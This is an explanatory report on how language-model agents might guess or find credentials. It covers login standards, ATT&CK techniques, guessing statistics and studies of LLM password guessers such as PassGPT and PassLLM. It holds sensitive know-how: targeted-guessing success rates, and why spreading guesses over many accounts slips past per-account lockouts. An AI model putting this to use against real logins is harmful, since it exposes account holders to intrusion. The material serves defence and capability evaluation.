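# Credential guessing and the use of public information by language-model agents, and how to measure them

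## Passwords, access tokens and public information as ways into a system

TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* reports that in May 2026 Google's language model Gemini entered the computer systems of three outside companies during a security test, by guessing passwords and by using a public repository of passwords. Both methods are far older than language models. A computer system admits whoever presents a valid credential, which is anything that proves an identity to the system, such as a password or an API key (the string that one program presents in order to use another). Whoever presents the credential may now be an agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line and chooses its own next steps.

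How an agent got a credential matters a good deal for judging the danger. An agent can guess a password only if the password is weak and the login allows wrong attempts, and it can find a working credential only if someone has left one in public.

### What happens at a login

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are a common reference for how logins ought to work. NIST writes them for federal agencies, but many other organisations follow them too. The chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* covers passwords. The user types the password, the browser sends it over an encrypted connection, and the system compares it with what it has on file. A well-built system stores a hash of the password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that scrambles the password and is practically impossible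 to reverse. At each login, the system hashes the submitted password in the same way and checks whether the two hashes match. Before hashing, it adds a salt, a random value of at least 32 bits that should differ between accounts, so that two people with the same password have different hashes.

A token is a machine-issued credential, usually a long random string, that a program presents instead of a password. After a user logs in to a website, the site issues one (NIST calls it a session secret) so that the browser doesn't have to send the password again with every page request. Developers use longer-lived tokens and API keys to let one program call another without a person logging in. Many of these credentials work for anyone who has a copy.

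The more random bits a token has, the harder it is to guess. A six-digit code has a million possible values, while a random 64-bit string has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. For one-time codes generated by an app or a small device, NIST requires a limit on wrong tries only below 64 bits and recommends one above that length. Guessing a long random token is infeasible, so anyone who logs in with one must have obtained it another way.

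### Guessing a credential and finding one

Credential guessing means trying likely passwords or other predictable credentials without having seen the right one. Each wrong guess is a failed login that the target's logs can record. *Brute Force* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attacker behaviour, calls guessing a risky option because it can cause a burst of failed logins and lock the accounts. In password spraying, attackers try one common password, or a short list, against many accounts, which keeps the number of failures on each account low.

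A default password is one that the manufacturer sets at the factory. An attacker can look it up in advance but doesn't know whether the owner has changed it, so trying it is still a guess, though one that takes little effort. MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts* (2017) records that APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, got into corporate networks through the default passwords of devices such as an internet phone, a printer and a video decoder.

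In credential stuffing, an attacker takes a username and password that leaked from one service and tries them on another. This works because people tend to use the same password for private and business accounts. MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Identity Information* lists this tendency among the things attackers count on.

An exposed credential is a working credential left where anyone can read it. The usual example is an API key in a public code repository, on a website such as GitHub where programmers share source code. A developer puts the key into a program for testing, forgets to remove it and publishes the program. Unless the owner has revoked the key, anyone who finds it can log in on the first try without guessing, and the login may look in the logs like the owner's own software.

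The two problems need separate defences, because measures against one do nothing about the other. Longer passwords and limits on wrong tries stop password guessing, while scanning published code for keys and revoking any that turn up deals with exposed keys.

### Online guessing, offline guessing and second factors

Online guessing targets a live login, which can count, slow or block attempts. A system's attempt limit is the number of failed logins it allows before it delays or blocks further tries. NIST caps this limit at 100 consecutive failures on one account, after which the system must disable the password until the user registers it again. The figure balances the attacker's chance of success (about 1 in 10,000 for 100 tries at a six-digit code) against the trouble of restoring accounts that hit the limit. Agencies may choose a lower number, but an attacker can use a very low limit to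 lock out legitimate users. MITRE ATT&CK records that APT28's tools, in one of their modes, sent over 300 attempts an hour at each account. A system that followed NIST's rule would have blocked such an attack in under twenty minutes.

Because an attacker gets so few tries, success depends on the quality of the first guesses. NIST therefore tells system operators to reject any new password on a blocklist of common, expected or already compromised ones. The list should cover the passwords an attacker would probably try before reaching the attempt limit, and NIST sees little benefit in making it much longer.

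In offline guessing, an attacker who has stolen a file of password hashes scrambles candidate passwords on their own machines and looks for a match. Only computing power limits the number of guesses, because the attempts don't go through a login system that could count them. A password that would survive a hundred guesses may be found quickly with billions. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, which accompanies an earlier edition of the guidelines, describes a significant gap between the password strength needed against online and offline guessing. Deliberately slow hash functions increase the computation each guess requires. NIST also advises a further scrambling step with a secret key that the system stores apart from the hashes, and considers brute force impractical as long as that key stays secret.

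A second factor is proof that a system requires in addition to the password, such as a one-time code from an app or a cryptographic key on a device. With a second factor, a guessed or leaked password is not enough to log in. NIST's rules require time-based codes to change at least every two minutes and allow the system to accept each code only once.

Second factors still have gaps. Some attackers send approval requests to a user's phone until the user taps yes to make them stop, and NIST has ruled out one design that was prone to this. A system issues a session token after the second check, so someone who steals the token does not have to pass that check again. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the extortion group LAPSUS$ may have used session tokens to enter its victims' networks. Tokens for programs often have no second factor, because no person is there to type a code.

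### What public information contributes

Public information is anything that can be learned about a target from open sources. Security writers call its use open-source intelligence, or OSINT. This information can improve guesses or make guessing unnecessary.

A login usually asks for a username as well as a password, and the username is often easy to work out. Staff names appear on company websites and social media. According to MITRE ATT&CK, an attacker can derive email addresses from these names. This works because most organisations build all their email addresses on one pattern, and many systems use the email address as the username. The names of servers and internal projects tend to follow patterns too. The public directory that translates internet names into addresses can also reveal which outside cloud services a company uses, and therefore which login pages its staff visit.

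Attackers can also use personal details in place of a password, by answering security questions. The answers are weak proof of identity when anyone can read them in an old social-media post. MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Identity Information* (2020) lists these answers among the data that attackers collect, along with email addresses and multi-factor authentication settings. NIST forbids questions such as "What was the name of your first pet?" when users choose passwords.

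According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Search Open Websites/Domains* (2022), code repositories can reveal the programming languages a company uses, the names of its employees and, by accident, its credentials and API keys. The same entry reports that HAFNIUM, a state-linked Chinese group, found leaked corporate credentials on GitHub, and that the extortion group ShinyHunters searched target companies' repositories for logins and keys. A key deleted from the current version of a program remains in the repository's earlier versions. The entry advises developers to scan code before they publish it and to also clear leaked credentials from the history. Revoking the key is more reliable, since somebody may already have copied it.

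Attackers can search public pages largely out of the target's sight, so ATT&CK advises defenders to concentrate on later stages of an attack, such as the first login.

### The same actions in ATT&CK

MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques based on real-world observations. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a way of pursuing that aim. Many techniques are divided into sub-techniques. The current version, version 20, dates from 13 October 2026. Its section on company networks contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). The routes described above fit into ATT&CK as follows.

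| Action | What the attacker holds before logging in | Failed logins to expect | ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a password | A list of likely candidates | Many, or a few on each of many accounts | Brute Force: Password Guessing, or Password Spraying |
| Trying a default password | The factory setting | Few | Valid Accounts: Default Accounts |
| Reusing a leaked password | A pair that worked elsewhere | About one for each account that does not match | Brute Force: Credential Stuffing |
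| Guessing offline | A stolen file of hashes | None during the guessing | Brute Force: Password Cracking |
| Using an exposed credential | The working credential | None | Search Open Websites/Domains: Code Repositories, then Valid Accounts |

ATT&CK's "Brute Force" category differs from credential guessing because it includes leaked passwords that the attacker has already seen and excludes default passwords, which ATT&CK classifies elsewhere. An intrusion reported under Brute Force may therefore have involved no guessing.

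In MITRE ATT&CK, searching for public information falls under the Reconnaissance tactic, which covers facts about a target's staff, network, organisation and websites. In March 2026 MITRE added an entry to this tactic, *Query Public AI Services*, for attackers who use a language model to gather and combine public information about possible targets. The entry names two groups that have done so, APT42 and Kimsuky.

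ATT&CK classifies the use of a working credential as Valid Accounts, whether the attacker guessed the credential or found it. The entry covers using existing accounts to get into a system, stay there, gain wider permissions and avoid notice. Its examples now include two campaigns in which attackers used AI agents.

### Logging in compared with exploiting a flaw

To exploit a software flaw, an attacker has to know about it and send input that makes the program do something its makers never intended. That can take programming skill and a lot of trial and error. An attacker with a valid credential uses the login as its makers designed it. Judging from what each route requires, getting in with a credential usually takes less technical skill, and more of the work is searching and choosing what to try. But ready-made attack code can make a well-known flaw as easy to use as a password, and moving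 further through a network may be hard however the attacker got in.

Agents may also reduce the difference in skill that the two routes require. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, a survey of agents in cyberattacks, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents reduce the time, expertise and resources an attacker needs at every stage, including exploiting flaws.

Guessing or finding credentials still depends on the target's mistakes. The countermeasures that MITRE ATT&CK recommends under Valid Accounts address such mistakes: unchanged factory passwords, passwords that staff also use privately, credentials in published code, accounts of people who left long ago, and logins without a second factor. If a target has avoided all of these, even a very capable agent will have little to guess or find. Software flaws are different, because even a careful company can run software with an error that its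 supplier has not discovered.

An attacker who uses a valid login is also harder to detect. The attacker may not need malicious software, so defenders have to look for unusual account activity, such as a login at a strange hour or two logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time.

### How researchers test agents

Xu and colleagues divide an agent into five parts: the model, perception, memory, reasoning and planning, and actions. Perception means turning web pages, logs and other material into a form the model can use. In a login task, the model reads its goal, calls a tool to open a page, receives the text, identifies a name that might be a username and selects its next action. The process repeats until the agent succeeds, stops trying or uses up its budget.

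A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Many security benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag tasks, which the player solves by finding and submitting a hidden string called the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where people or agents can practice multi-step attacks. A password found on one machine may give access to the next.

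A solved task shows that the agent reached the goal. To learn how, researchers need the trace, the full log of the agent's actions and what it saw in return. They use the trace to try to establish the provenance of an answer or credential, that is, whether the agent exploited a flaw to get it, found it, recalled it from its training data or guessed it. One agent may capture a flag by exploiting the flaw that the task's author planted, and another by trying a weak password that the author left in by accident. Both get the same score. Guessing the password is no evidence of skill at exploiting flaws, but it may be better evidence of how the agent would fare against a company with careless security.

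Even a complete trace does not measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than without it. People can also read public repositories and try factory passwords, so estimating uplift requires a comparison with people working without the model.

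## What the mathematics of guessing predicts

An attacker at a live login gets only a few tries, so what matters is the chance that one of them is right. Researchers measured this chance for human-chosen passwords well before language models could guess them. Their figures give an upper bound on the success rate of any guesser, human or machine, that doesn't know whose account it is.

### Success within b guesses

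Bonneau (2012), in *The science of guessing*, treats a password as a random draw from a distribution. Rank all the passwords that people use by popularity, and write p₁ for the share of accounts that have the most common one, p₂ for the share that have the second, and so on. An attacker who may try b passwords on each account does best by trying the b most common ones. The share of accounts this opens is a sum:

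success within b guesses = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_b

The formula assumes that the attacker knows the true ranking. A real attacker with an imperfect list does worse.

To estimate the ranking, Bonneau needed a very large set of passwords, preferably without seeing any of them. Yahoo let him run a collecting program in front of its login servers for 48 hours in May 2011. The program mixed each password with a secret random value before hashing it, and that value no longer existed when the analysis began. Bonneau could therefore count how many of the 69.3 million users shared a password but not recover the password itself.

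The most common password belonged to 1.08% of users. For ten guesses, Bonneau reports the result as an effective key length, the length of a random string that would give the same protection. It was 9.1 bits, equivalent to a combination lock with about 550 settings, which ten tries would open about 1.8% of the time. His rule of thumb rounds this to 10 bits and around 1% of accounts. Leaked passwords from two gaming sites, RockYou and Battlefield Heroes, gave figures within one bit of Yahoo's.

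Converting Bonneau's other estimates in the same way gives a rough curve:

| Guesses per account | Share of accounts opened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | about 8% (English-speaking users) |
| about 55,000 | 25% |
| about 2.1 million | 50% (extrapolated) |
| about 106 million | 75% (extrapolated) |

The first guess opens more accounts than the next nine combined. Later guesses open fewer and fewer, and an attacker needs millions of guesses per account to open half of the accounts. That many guesses is feasible offline, but not at a login that limits failed attempts.

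These users chose their passwords under very few rules. One of Yahoo's registration forms had no minimum length. The other required at least six characters and displayed a strength meter, but its passwords were almost as easy to guess online. Bonneau allows that a stricter policy might do much better. NIST now requires the blocklist of common passwords, and at least 15 characters where the password is the only factor. A blocklist removes the first terms of the sum, but the benefit depends on what the refused users choose instead. If they all choose the same slightly altered password, its probability becomes the new p₁. NIST therefore requires systems to offer guidance on choosing a strong password, which it considers particularly important after a refusal. The Yahoo figures describe consumers in 2011, and administrators setting passwords on company servers may behave differently.

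### Why averages mislead

People often describe the strength of passwords by their entropy, a measure of average uncertainty in bits, but entropy can be high even when many accounts are easy to guess. Suppose that half the users of a site choose the same password and the other half each have a random 128-bit string. The entropy of this distribution is 65 bits, but an attacker who tries the most common password first opens half the accounts with one guess.

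Entropy is the wrong measure here because it corresponds roughly to the number of yes-or-no questions an attacker would need if each question could cover a whole set of passwords, such as "is it one of these million?" At a login, the attacker can test only one password at a time. A failed guess rules out one candidate and leaves the order of the others unchanged, so the attacker never learns whether a guess was close.

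A few extreme accounts can dominate the average number of guesses needed to find a password, even though the average seems a more natural measure. In the RockYou data, over twenty of some 32 million users appear to have had random 128-bit strings as passwords. These accounts alone push the average to at least 2¹⁰⁶ guesses, a number with 32 digits, although a real attacker would give up on them and most of the other passwords are far easier to guess. Bonneau cites proofs that, for any success rate below 100%, a password distribution can have arbitrarily high entropy and still let an attacker reach that rate with little work.

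Estimates of a single password's entropy, based on its length and mix of character types, have also been poor predictors of which passwords attackers crack. NIST's current rules forbid systems from requiring such a mix.

### Knowing the group and knowing the person

In trawling, an attacker tries popular passwords on many accounts, regardless of who owns the accounts, whereas in targeted guessing the attacker chooses guesses for one particular person.

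Knowing only what group the users belong to helps a trawling attacker little. Bonneau simulated attacks of 1,000 guesses per account, using either a list drawn from the target group's own passwords or a worldwide list. For English speakers, the group's list opened 8.0% of accounts and the worldwide list 7.9%. The difference was largest for Portuguese speakers, at 11.1% against 5.1%. An attacker who used men's most popular passwords against women, or the reverse, opened only 10 to 15% fewer accounts than with the matching list.

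Facts about an individual can change the ranking much more. Suppose one person in fifty builds a password from their first name and year of birth, always in the same pattern. In a worldwide ranking, these passwords are scattered over thousands of entries, most too rare to be worth trying. But an attacker who knows the target's name and birth year has a 2% chance of success with a single guess, which is better than the chance with the most popular password at Yahoo. In principle, such knowledge can't make the attacker worse off on average, since the attacker can ignore it and use the general list.

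In *Targeted online password guessing* (2016), Wang, Zhang and colleagues built seven probability models, called TarGuess, for attackers who hold different kinds of data about a victim. They tested the models on ten large sets of real passwords and reported how often the right password came up within 100 guesses. TarGuess-I works from personal details and TarGuess-II from a "sister password", one that leaked from another of the victim's accounts. TarGuess-III and IV combine the two kinds of data.

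| Model | What the attacker holds | Result within 100 guesses, normal users | Result within 100 guesses, security-savvy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| TarGuess-I | Personal details | 46% better than the leading earlier method | 142% better |
| TarGuess-II | A leaked password from another site | 72% better than the leading earlier method | 169% better |
| TarGuess-III and IV | Both | Over 73% of accounts opened | Over 32% opened |

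The percentages for TarGuess-I and II are relative improvements of one guessing method over another, not shares of accounts opened. If an older method opened 10% of accounts, a 46% improvement would bring that to 14.6%. These percentages show how much a better ordering of guesses helps an attacker who already has the data, but not how much the data itself helps.

The 73% figure applies only to an attacker who already has a password that the victim used elsewhere, so it does not mean that an attacker could open three accounts in four just by reading social-media profiles. *Pass2Edit*, a later guessing model, gives an idea of how much the leaked password helps without personal details. Within 100 guesses, it opened 24.2% of common users' accounts and 11.7% of security-savvy users' accounts, counting only cases where the second password differed from the leaked one. The two studies used different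 test data, so subtracting 24 from 73 would not show how much personal details add. *Pass2Edit*'s 24% is about three times the success rate of trying the 1,000 most popular passwords against Yahoo's English speakers, with a tenth of the guesses.

An old password helps in guessing the current one because people tend to alter their passwords instead of inventing new ones. Bonneau notes that many users choose a predictably related password when forced to change theirs. An agent that searches public sources therefore gains much more from an old leak containing one of an employee's passwords than from a staff page.

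### How many tries a system allows

The system's owner chooses b. NIST's current guidelines (SP 800-63B-4, July 2025) cap consecutive failures at 100, which happens to be the number of guesses that Wang and colleagues gave their models. Their results would therefore be possible on a system that allows all 100 failures, unless it also has a second factor or a good blocklist.

Many systems allow fewer attempts. In 2012 Bonneau found that federal guidelines recommended three tries and usability research recommended ten, but that sites often set no limit. In ARIN's *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), an anonymous user asked the American Registry for Internet Numbers, which hands out internet addresses, to stop locking accounts after five failures. The user proposed moving closer to NIST's limit of 100 and adding growing delays or a test to check that a human is present.

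It also matters whether the allowance of guesses renews. Unlike NIST's limit, the one set by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes standards for secure web applications, renews every hour. *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of version 4 of OWASP's verification standard, permits at most 100 failed attempts per hour on one account, or 2,400 a day. If the hourly cap were the only protection, an attacker could make 55,000 guesses in about 23 days, enough on the Yahoo curve to open a quarter of accounts. The cap therefore needs the other controls OWASP lists with it, which include blocking common passwords and restricting logins from unusual places.

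NIST's rule counts consecutive failures with no time window, so waiting does not by itself allow more guesses. A successful login by the account's owner resets the count.

### Two hundred accounts

A limit on each account does little against an attacker who doesn't mind which account opens. Suppose that ten guesses open 0.5% of accounts. This is about what Bonneau's data imply for the most careful group he identified, users who had changed their password at least five times. One account will then resist the attack 99.5% of the time. If a company has 200 accounts and their passwords are independent, the chance that all of them resist is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%. The chance of opening at least one is

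1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If ten guesses succeed against 1.8% of accounts, the rate Bonneau measured for Yahoo users as a whole, an attacker who makes up to ten guesses on each of 200 accounts has about a 97% chance of getting into at least one. A limit of 100 wrong guesses per account doesn't stop this attack, because no account receives more than ten. A defender also has to count failures across accounts, where the total can reach 2,000 and is far more conspicuous than ten failures on one account.

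Independence is a strong assumption, because staff may follow the same password policy or an administrator may have set up all the accounts with one starting password. In the extreme case, all 200 accounts share a single password. If ten guesses have a 0.5% chance of including it, the chance of getting in stays at 0.5%, but success opens every account. Real companies fall between this case and full independence, so the 63% is best taken as an illustration of how quickly small chances add up.

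An attacker may need only one account if it gives access to other systems. If the attacker wants a particular person's account, trying the other 199 doesn't help, and the chance of success is still 0.5%.

### Why nobody guesses a random token

All of these attacks depend on some passwords being more popular than others. A properly generated token is equally likely to be any of N possible values, so the order of guesses doesn't matter, and the probability of success within b guesses is b/N regardless of the attacker's skill or knowledge of the target.

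A 128-bit token has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a year, far more than any live service would answer, would have about a 1 in 10²² chance of finding a particular token. Even if a billion valid tokens were in circulation and any of them would do, the chance would be about one in ten trillion. Bonneau called 128 bits "a conservative choice" for the random value that protected the Yahoo passwords against brute force.

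Short codes still need an attempt limit, because N is small. For codes that a system sends to a user's phone, NIST adds that issuing a new code must not reset the count of failed attempts. Otherwise an attacker could keep requesting new codes and never run out of attempts.

A long token can still be predictable. If a program derives a token from the second at which the token was created, an attacker who knows the method and the year has only about 31.5 million candidates to try, equivalent to about 25 bits. So when a report says that an agent "guessed" an access token, and the token wasn't stolen, it must have been predictable in some such way, left at its default value, or exposed somewhere the agent could read it. Each of these is a mistake by the token's maker or owner, and the agent's success is not evidence that it can guess random strings.

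### What a language model could add

A model could order the guesses better. This would help little with trawling, because the worldwide list of popular passwords already performs almost as well as the best possible list for English speakers. Targeted guessing has more room for improvement. TarGuess outperformed earlier methods by wide margins with the same number of tries, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing might find connections between a person's details and their likely passwords that a fixed formula misses, though experiments would need to confirm this.

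Researching each target could also take much less human labour. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers have almost always had to choose between attacking millions of people with one generic method and studying a few valuable targets closely, because close study takes human labour. They expect language models to let attackers combine close study with attacks on millions of people.

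In one of their experiments, models searched half a million emails of 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company, for passwords and other sensitive data. The language model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of what it flagged as passwords was correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. The scan cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest model services, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. The researchers already had the emails, so the experiment doesn't measure the cost of finding information on the open web, but it suggests that machine reading can cost very little. If research on a target raised the chance of entry from 2% to 5%, and the account was worth $100 to the attacker, the research would be profitable at any cost below $3, and few people would do it for that little.

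Carlini and colleagues doubted that the models of the time would much help government hackers, who can already afford to study their targets. They thought the main effect would be on criminals seeking profit.

Guessing slowly over a long period is less new, since a simple script can already make one guess an hour for months. Unlike the script, an agent could use the time between guesses to look for more information and revise its list, although it would learn almost nothing from the wrong guesses themselves.

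A model can't raise the number of guesses a system accepts. If a login stops accepting guesses after 100 failures, even the best guesser succeeds only when the password is among its first 100 candidates. The attacker can instead spread attempts over more accounts, look for a login with no limit, or search for an exposed credential that works on the first try.

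## Experiments on language models as password guessers

In most experiments on language models as password guessers, researchers split a file of passwords that leaked years ago, train a model on one part and have it generate a fixed number of guesses. A program then counts how many passwords from the other part appear among the guesses. These experiments involve no login, and the score measures only how good the guesses are, not any other part of an attack.

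### PassGPT and its successors

A language model can write a password one character at a time. At each step it gives every possible next character a probability that depends on the characters before it. The probability of the whole password is the product of these:

P(password) = P(1st character) × P(2nd, given the 1st) × P(3rd, given the first two) × …

Older statistical guessers are simpler. A Markov model predicts each character from only the previous few. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) learns how often people use templates, such as a word followed by two digits, then fills them in.

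Hitaj and two colleagues introduced PassGPT in 2023. It has the architecture of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but they trained it from scratch using only leaked passwords. SRI, the research institute where Hitaj works, quotes him as saying that PassGPT guessed twice as many unseen passwords "as any prior model".

The claim that PassGPT finds twice as many passwords as other guessers is too broad. *PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026) compares PassGPT with several other guessers on passwords from the RockYou leak. After 100 million guesses, PassGPT had found 19.37% of the test passwords. The best guesser built on a pair of competing neural networks, the approach PassGPT was meant to replace, had found about half as many, 9.51%. But Hashcat, a standard cracking program that applies hand-written rules to a word list, had found more passwords than PassGPT at 100,000,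 one million and ten million guesses.

| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0095% | 0.010% | 0.0093% |
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | not reported | 19.37% | 22.53% |

Anand and colleagues made their own model, PassGPT+, by taking GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text, and training it further on 9.5 million RockYou passwords. They tested it on 2.4 million others. This further training took 30 hours on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, which a hobbyist could afford.

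The percentages in the upper rows look small next to the 1.8% of Yahoo accounts that ten guesses would open on Bonneau's figures. This is because Anand and colleagues count each distinct password once, however many people chose it, and exclude from the test set every password that also appears in the training set. Popular passwords, which give an online attacker most of the early successes, therefore hardly affect the score. The score mainly reflects how well a model guesses rare passwords, which is useful to an attacker with a stolen password file and plenty of computing time.

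Anand and colleagues credit PassGPT+'s gain over PassGPT to what GPT-2 had learned from ordinary language. This is plausible, since people make passwords out of words, but PassGPT+ also has 12 layers instead of 8 and went through its training data three times instead of once. Anand and colleagues concede that they did not test the three changes separately and ran each test only once.

Their second test is more informative about the threat. They took passwords from a 2020 collection of leaks, removed every one that occurs in RockYou, and ran PassGPT+ on a sample of the rest without retraining the model. It guessed 17.72% of them within 100 million guesses, which is 79% of its success rate on RockYou. Evidently, an attacker can still learn a lot about newer passwords from a 2009 leak. But both tests covered only passwords of at most ten characters, which are too short under NIST's current rules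 when the password is the only authentication factor.

Other designs have had mixed success. *PagPassGPT* (2024) builds on PassGPT by guiding each guess with a pattern. Anand and colleagues also tried diffusion, the method behind many image generators. Their model starts with a fully masked password and fills in the characters over many steps. It found 0.03% of the test passwords after ten million guesses, compared with 5.66% for PassGPT+. Small errors matter more in passwords than in images because a single wrong character makes a guess fail.

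### Guessing for one person

Zou, An and Wang (2025), in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, found their largest gains in targeted guessing. Their system, PassLLM, fine-tunes open models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen on passwords using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. They tested it on 11 sets of real passwords and compared it with the best earlier method for each kind of attack.

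| What the guesser has | Success rate relative to the best earlier method |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person (trawling) | 3 to 17% higher |
| Personal details | 15 to 46% higher |
| The person's password from another site | 6 to 14% higher |
| Both | 13 to 36% higher |

Using only personal details, PassLLM guessed the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of common users within 100 guesses, the maximum number of failed attempts NIST allows.

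Much of this success doesn't depend on the language model. If PassLLM was at most 46% better than its best rival, an attacker with the same personal details and that older software would have opened at least 68% as many accounts as PassLLM did in every one of these tests (1 divided by 1.46). PassLLM's improvement over older methods is also no bigger than the one that Wang and colleagues made in 2016 with TarGuess, although the two teams measured their gains on different data.

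Li and Wang (2026), in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, report success rates within 100 guesses that are 8.52 to 27.66% higher than those of earlier models. They also found a better way to mix popular passwords into the list of guesses, which improved the success rate by 9.21% over the previous mixing method. Some of the progress in this field therefore comes from how researchers assemble the list, and an attacker could copy that without a better model.

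### How much the instruction matters

PassLLM guesses passwords in response to a short written instruction. Zou and colleagues concluded that the instruction's wording makes little difference, but Mazin, Zorin and colleagues dispute this in *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing* (2026). They tested the trawling version of PassLLM, which runs on a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on RockYou passwords. With the original instruction and up to 20,000 guesses, it found 2.02% of a held-out set of RockYou passwords.

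Mazin and colleagues then had larger general-purpose models rewrite the instruction over as many as 100 rounds. A program scored each new wording by the number of passwords PassLLM found with it, and each round started from the best wordings of the previous one. The best wording, written by a pair of large models from the Qwen and Gemini families, reached 8.48%. The best from a model small enough to run on a single graphics card reached 8.28%.

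The fourfold gain is probably slightly overstated. Mazin and colleagues chose the best wording by its score on the same test passwords they used to report the result, so part of that score may be due to chance. Chance can't explain most of it, because the average wording in the best run still scored 6.89%. In the other two runs, some wordings found no passwords.

This experiment shows that testing a model with a single instruction can badly underestimate its ability. It doesn't measure how well a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can guess, because the large models only wrote instructions and the small model did all the guessing.

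### Small models without password training

*When Intelligence Fails* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary language models, with no training on passwords, could guess a person's password from a profile. A program generated profiles of 20,000 fictitious people, each with a name, username, date of birth, location, hobbies, favourite word and email address. Three small open models received each profile with a single instruction asking for ten likely passwords. TinyLlama and Falcon-RW-1B have roughly a billion parameters each, and Flan-T5-Small is smaller. The paper gives results for five traditional methods for comparison.

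| Method | Right on the first guess | Within 5 guesses | Within 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-1B | 0.00% | 0.53% | 0.64% |
| Flan-T5-Small | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| TinyLlama | 0.00% | 0.51% | 1.34% |
| Keyboard patterns | 6.5% | 12.2% | 17.0% |
| Hand-written rules | 8.3% | 15.6% | 21.9% |
| Combining personal details | 10.7% | 18.3% | 24.5% |
| Markov model | 12.9% | 21.7% | 30.4% |
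| PCFG | 13.2% | 22.5% | 31.1% |

TinyLlama found about 270 of the 20,000 passwords within ten guesses, while the PCFG found over 6,000. The 270 figure overstates TinyLlama's success, because the scoring ignored capital letters and symbols, which a real login would check. When Rehman and colleagues required an exact match, the language models guessed none of the passwords correctly.

The exact figures may be unreliable. Rehman and colleagues give the ten-guess result for hand-written rules as 21.9% in their table and 33.07% in their text. They name Flan-T5-Small as the best language model, although TinyLlama scored more than twice as high. They list three traditional methods that are missing from the table, and they do not explain how they trained the Markov model and the PCFG that appear in it. These errors are unlikely to reverse the gap between the language models and the traditional methods,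 because it is so wide.

A more serious weakness is that Rehman and colleagues don't explain where the fictitious people's passwords came from. Random strings would have defeated every method, so a success rate of 31% means many of the passwords followed a pattern. If a program built them from each profile, for instance by joining a name to a year, the traditional methods did well because they join names to years too. Real people's passwords are harder to guess. PassLLM, which was trained on real passwords, needed 100 guesses to reach the success rates that simple recipes reached here in ten.

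The limit on answer length may also have handicapped the models. It was 50 to 80 word fragments, or five to eight for each of ten passwords, including the list numbering, so some answers may have ended before the tenth guess. Flan-T5-Small scored the same with one, five and ten guesses, so its later guesses added no successes.

TinyLlama had not been trained on passwords, which explains its failure better than its size does, since the guesser that Mazin and colleagues used has less than half as many parameters. Rehman and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The models produced strings that look like passwords but missed the habits people follow when making them, such as adding a year or capitalising a particular word.

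A frontier model follows instructions far more reliably than the three tiny models tested, and its training data may well include leaked passwords, since anyone can download the RockYou list. It might match or beat a PCFG, or it might refuse the task. We can't determine which from tests of tiny models on invented people. A fair test would give a current frontier model the details of real, consenting people and compare it with PassLLM and the older methods at ten and at 100 guesses.

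### Researching the victim first

In all these experiments, the guesser is given its facts. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to have a language model collect them. A model would first gather information about the victim on its own, for example from social media. A model trained on passwords would then generate the ones most likely for that person. In the notation above, it would rank candidates by P(password, given the facts) instead of by P(password). Existing tools use personal details more crudely, by turning them into a word list for an ordinary cracking program.

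Carlini and colleagues tested neither step. They list the idea among attacks that they consider feasible but saw no easy way to demonstrate realistically and ethically. Zou and colleagues have since shown with PassLLM that the second step works. The nearest thing to a test of the first step is Carlini and colleagues' search of the Enron emails, which didn't involve the open web or any guessing.

Outside research may help a model guess passwords. *KAPG* (2025) states that guessers trained only on leaked passwords tend to miss passwords based on knowledge of the wider world, which rarely appears in the leaks. According to the same paper, though, simply adding outside knowledge to the training weakens what the model learns about real passwords and makes it less accurate overall. More facts about a victim can therefore lead to worse guesses if the model hasn't learned which kinds of facts people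 use in passwords.

The personal details also have to be correct. If a model found the right details for half of its targets but confused the others with people of the same name, and guesses from the wrong details never succeeded, PassLLM's success rate of 12.54 to 31.63% would fall to about 6 to 16%. The true loss depends on how often models make such mistakes, which can't be measured in an experiment that supplies the details.

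### What a test without a login leaves out

These experiments often allow far more guesses than a login would accept. *Pass2Edit* cites a finding that 65% of top sites use measures such as lockouts or rate limits. Under the OWASP cap of 100 failures an hour, PassLLM's 20,000 guesses would take more than eight days for each account, and PassGPT+'s 100 million guesses would take 114 years. NIST's cap would end both attacks after 100 guesses. Of the results above, only those for 100 guesses or fewer apply directly to online guessing.

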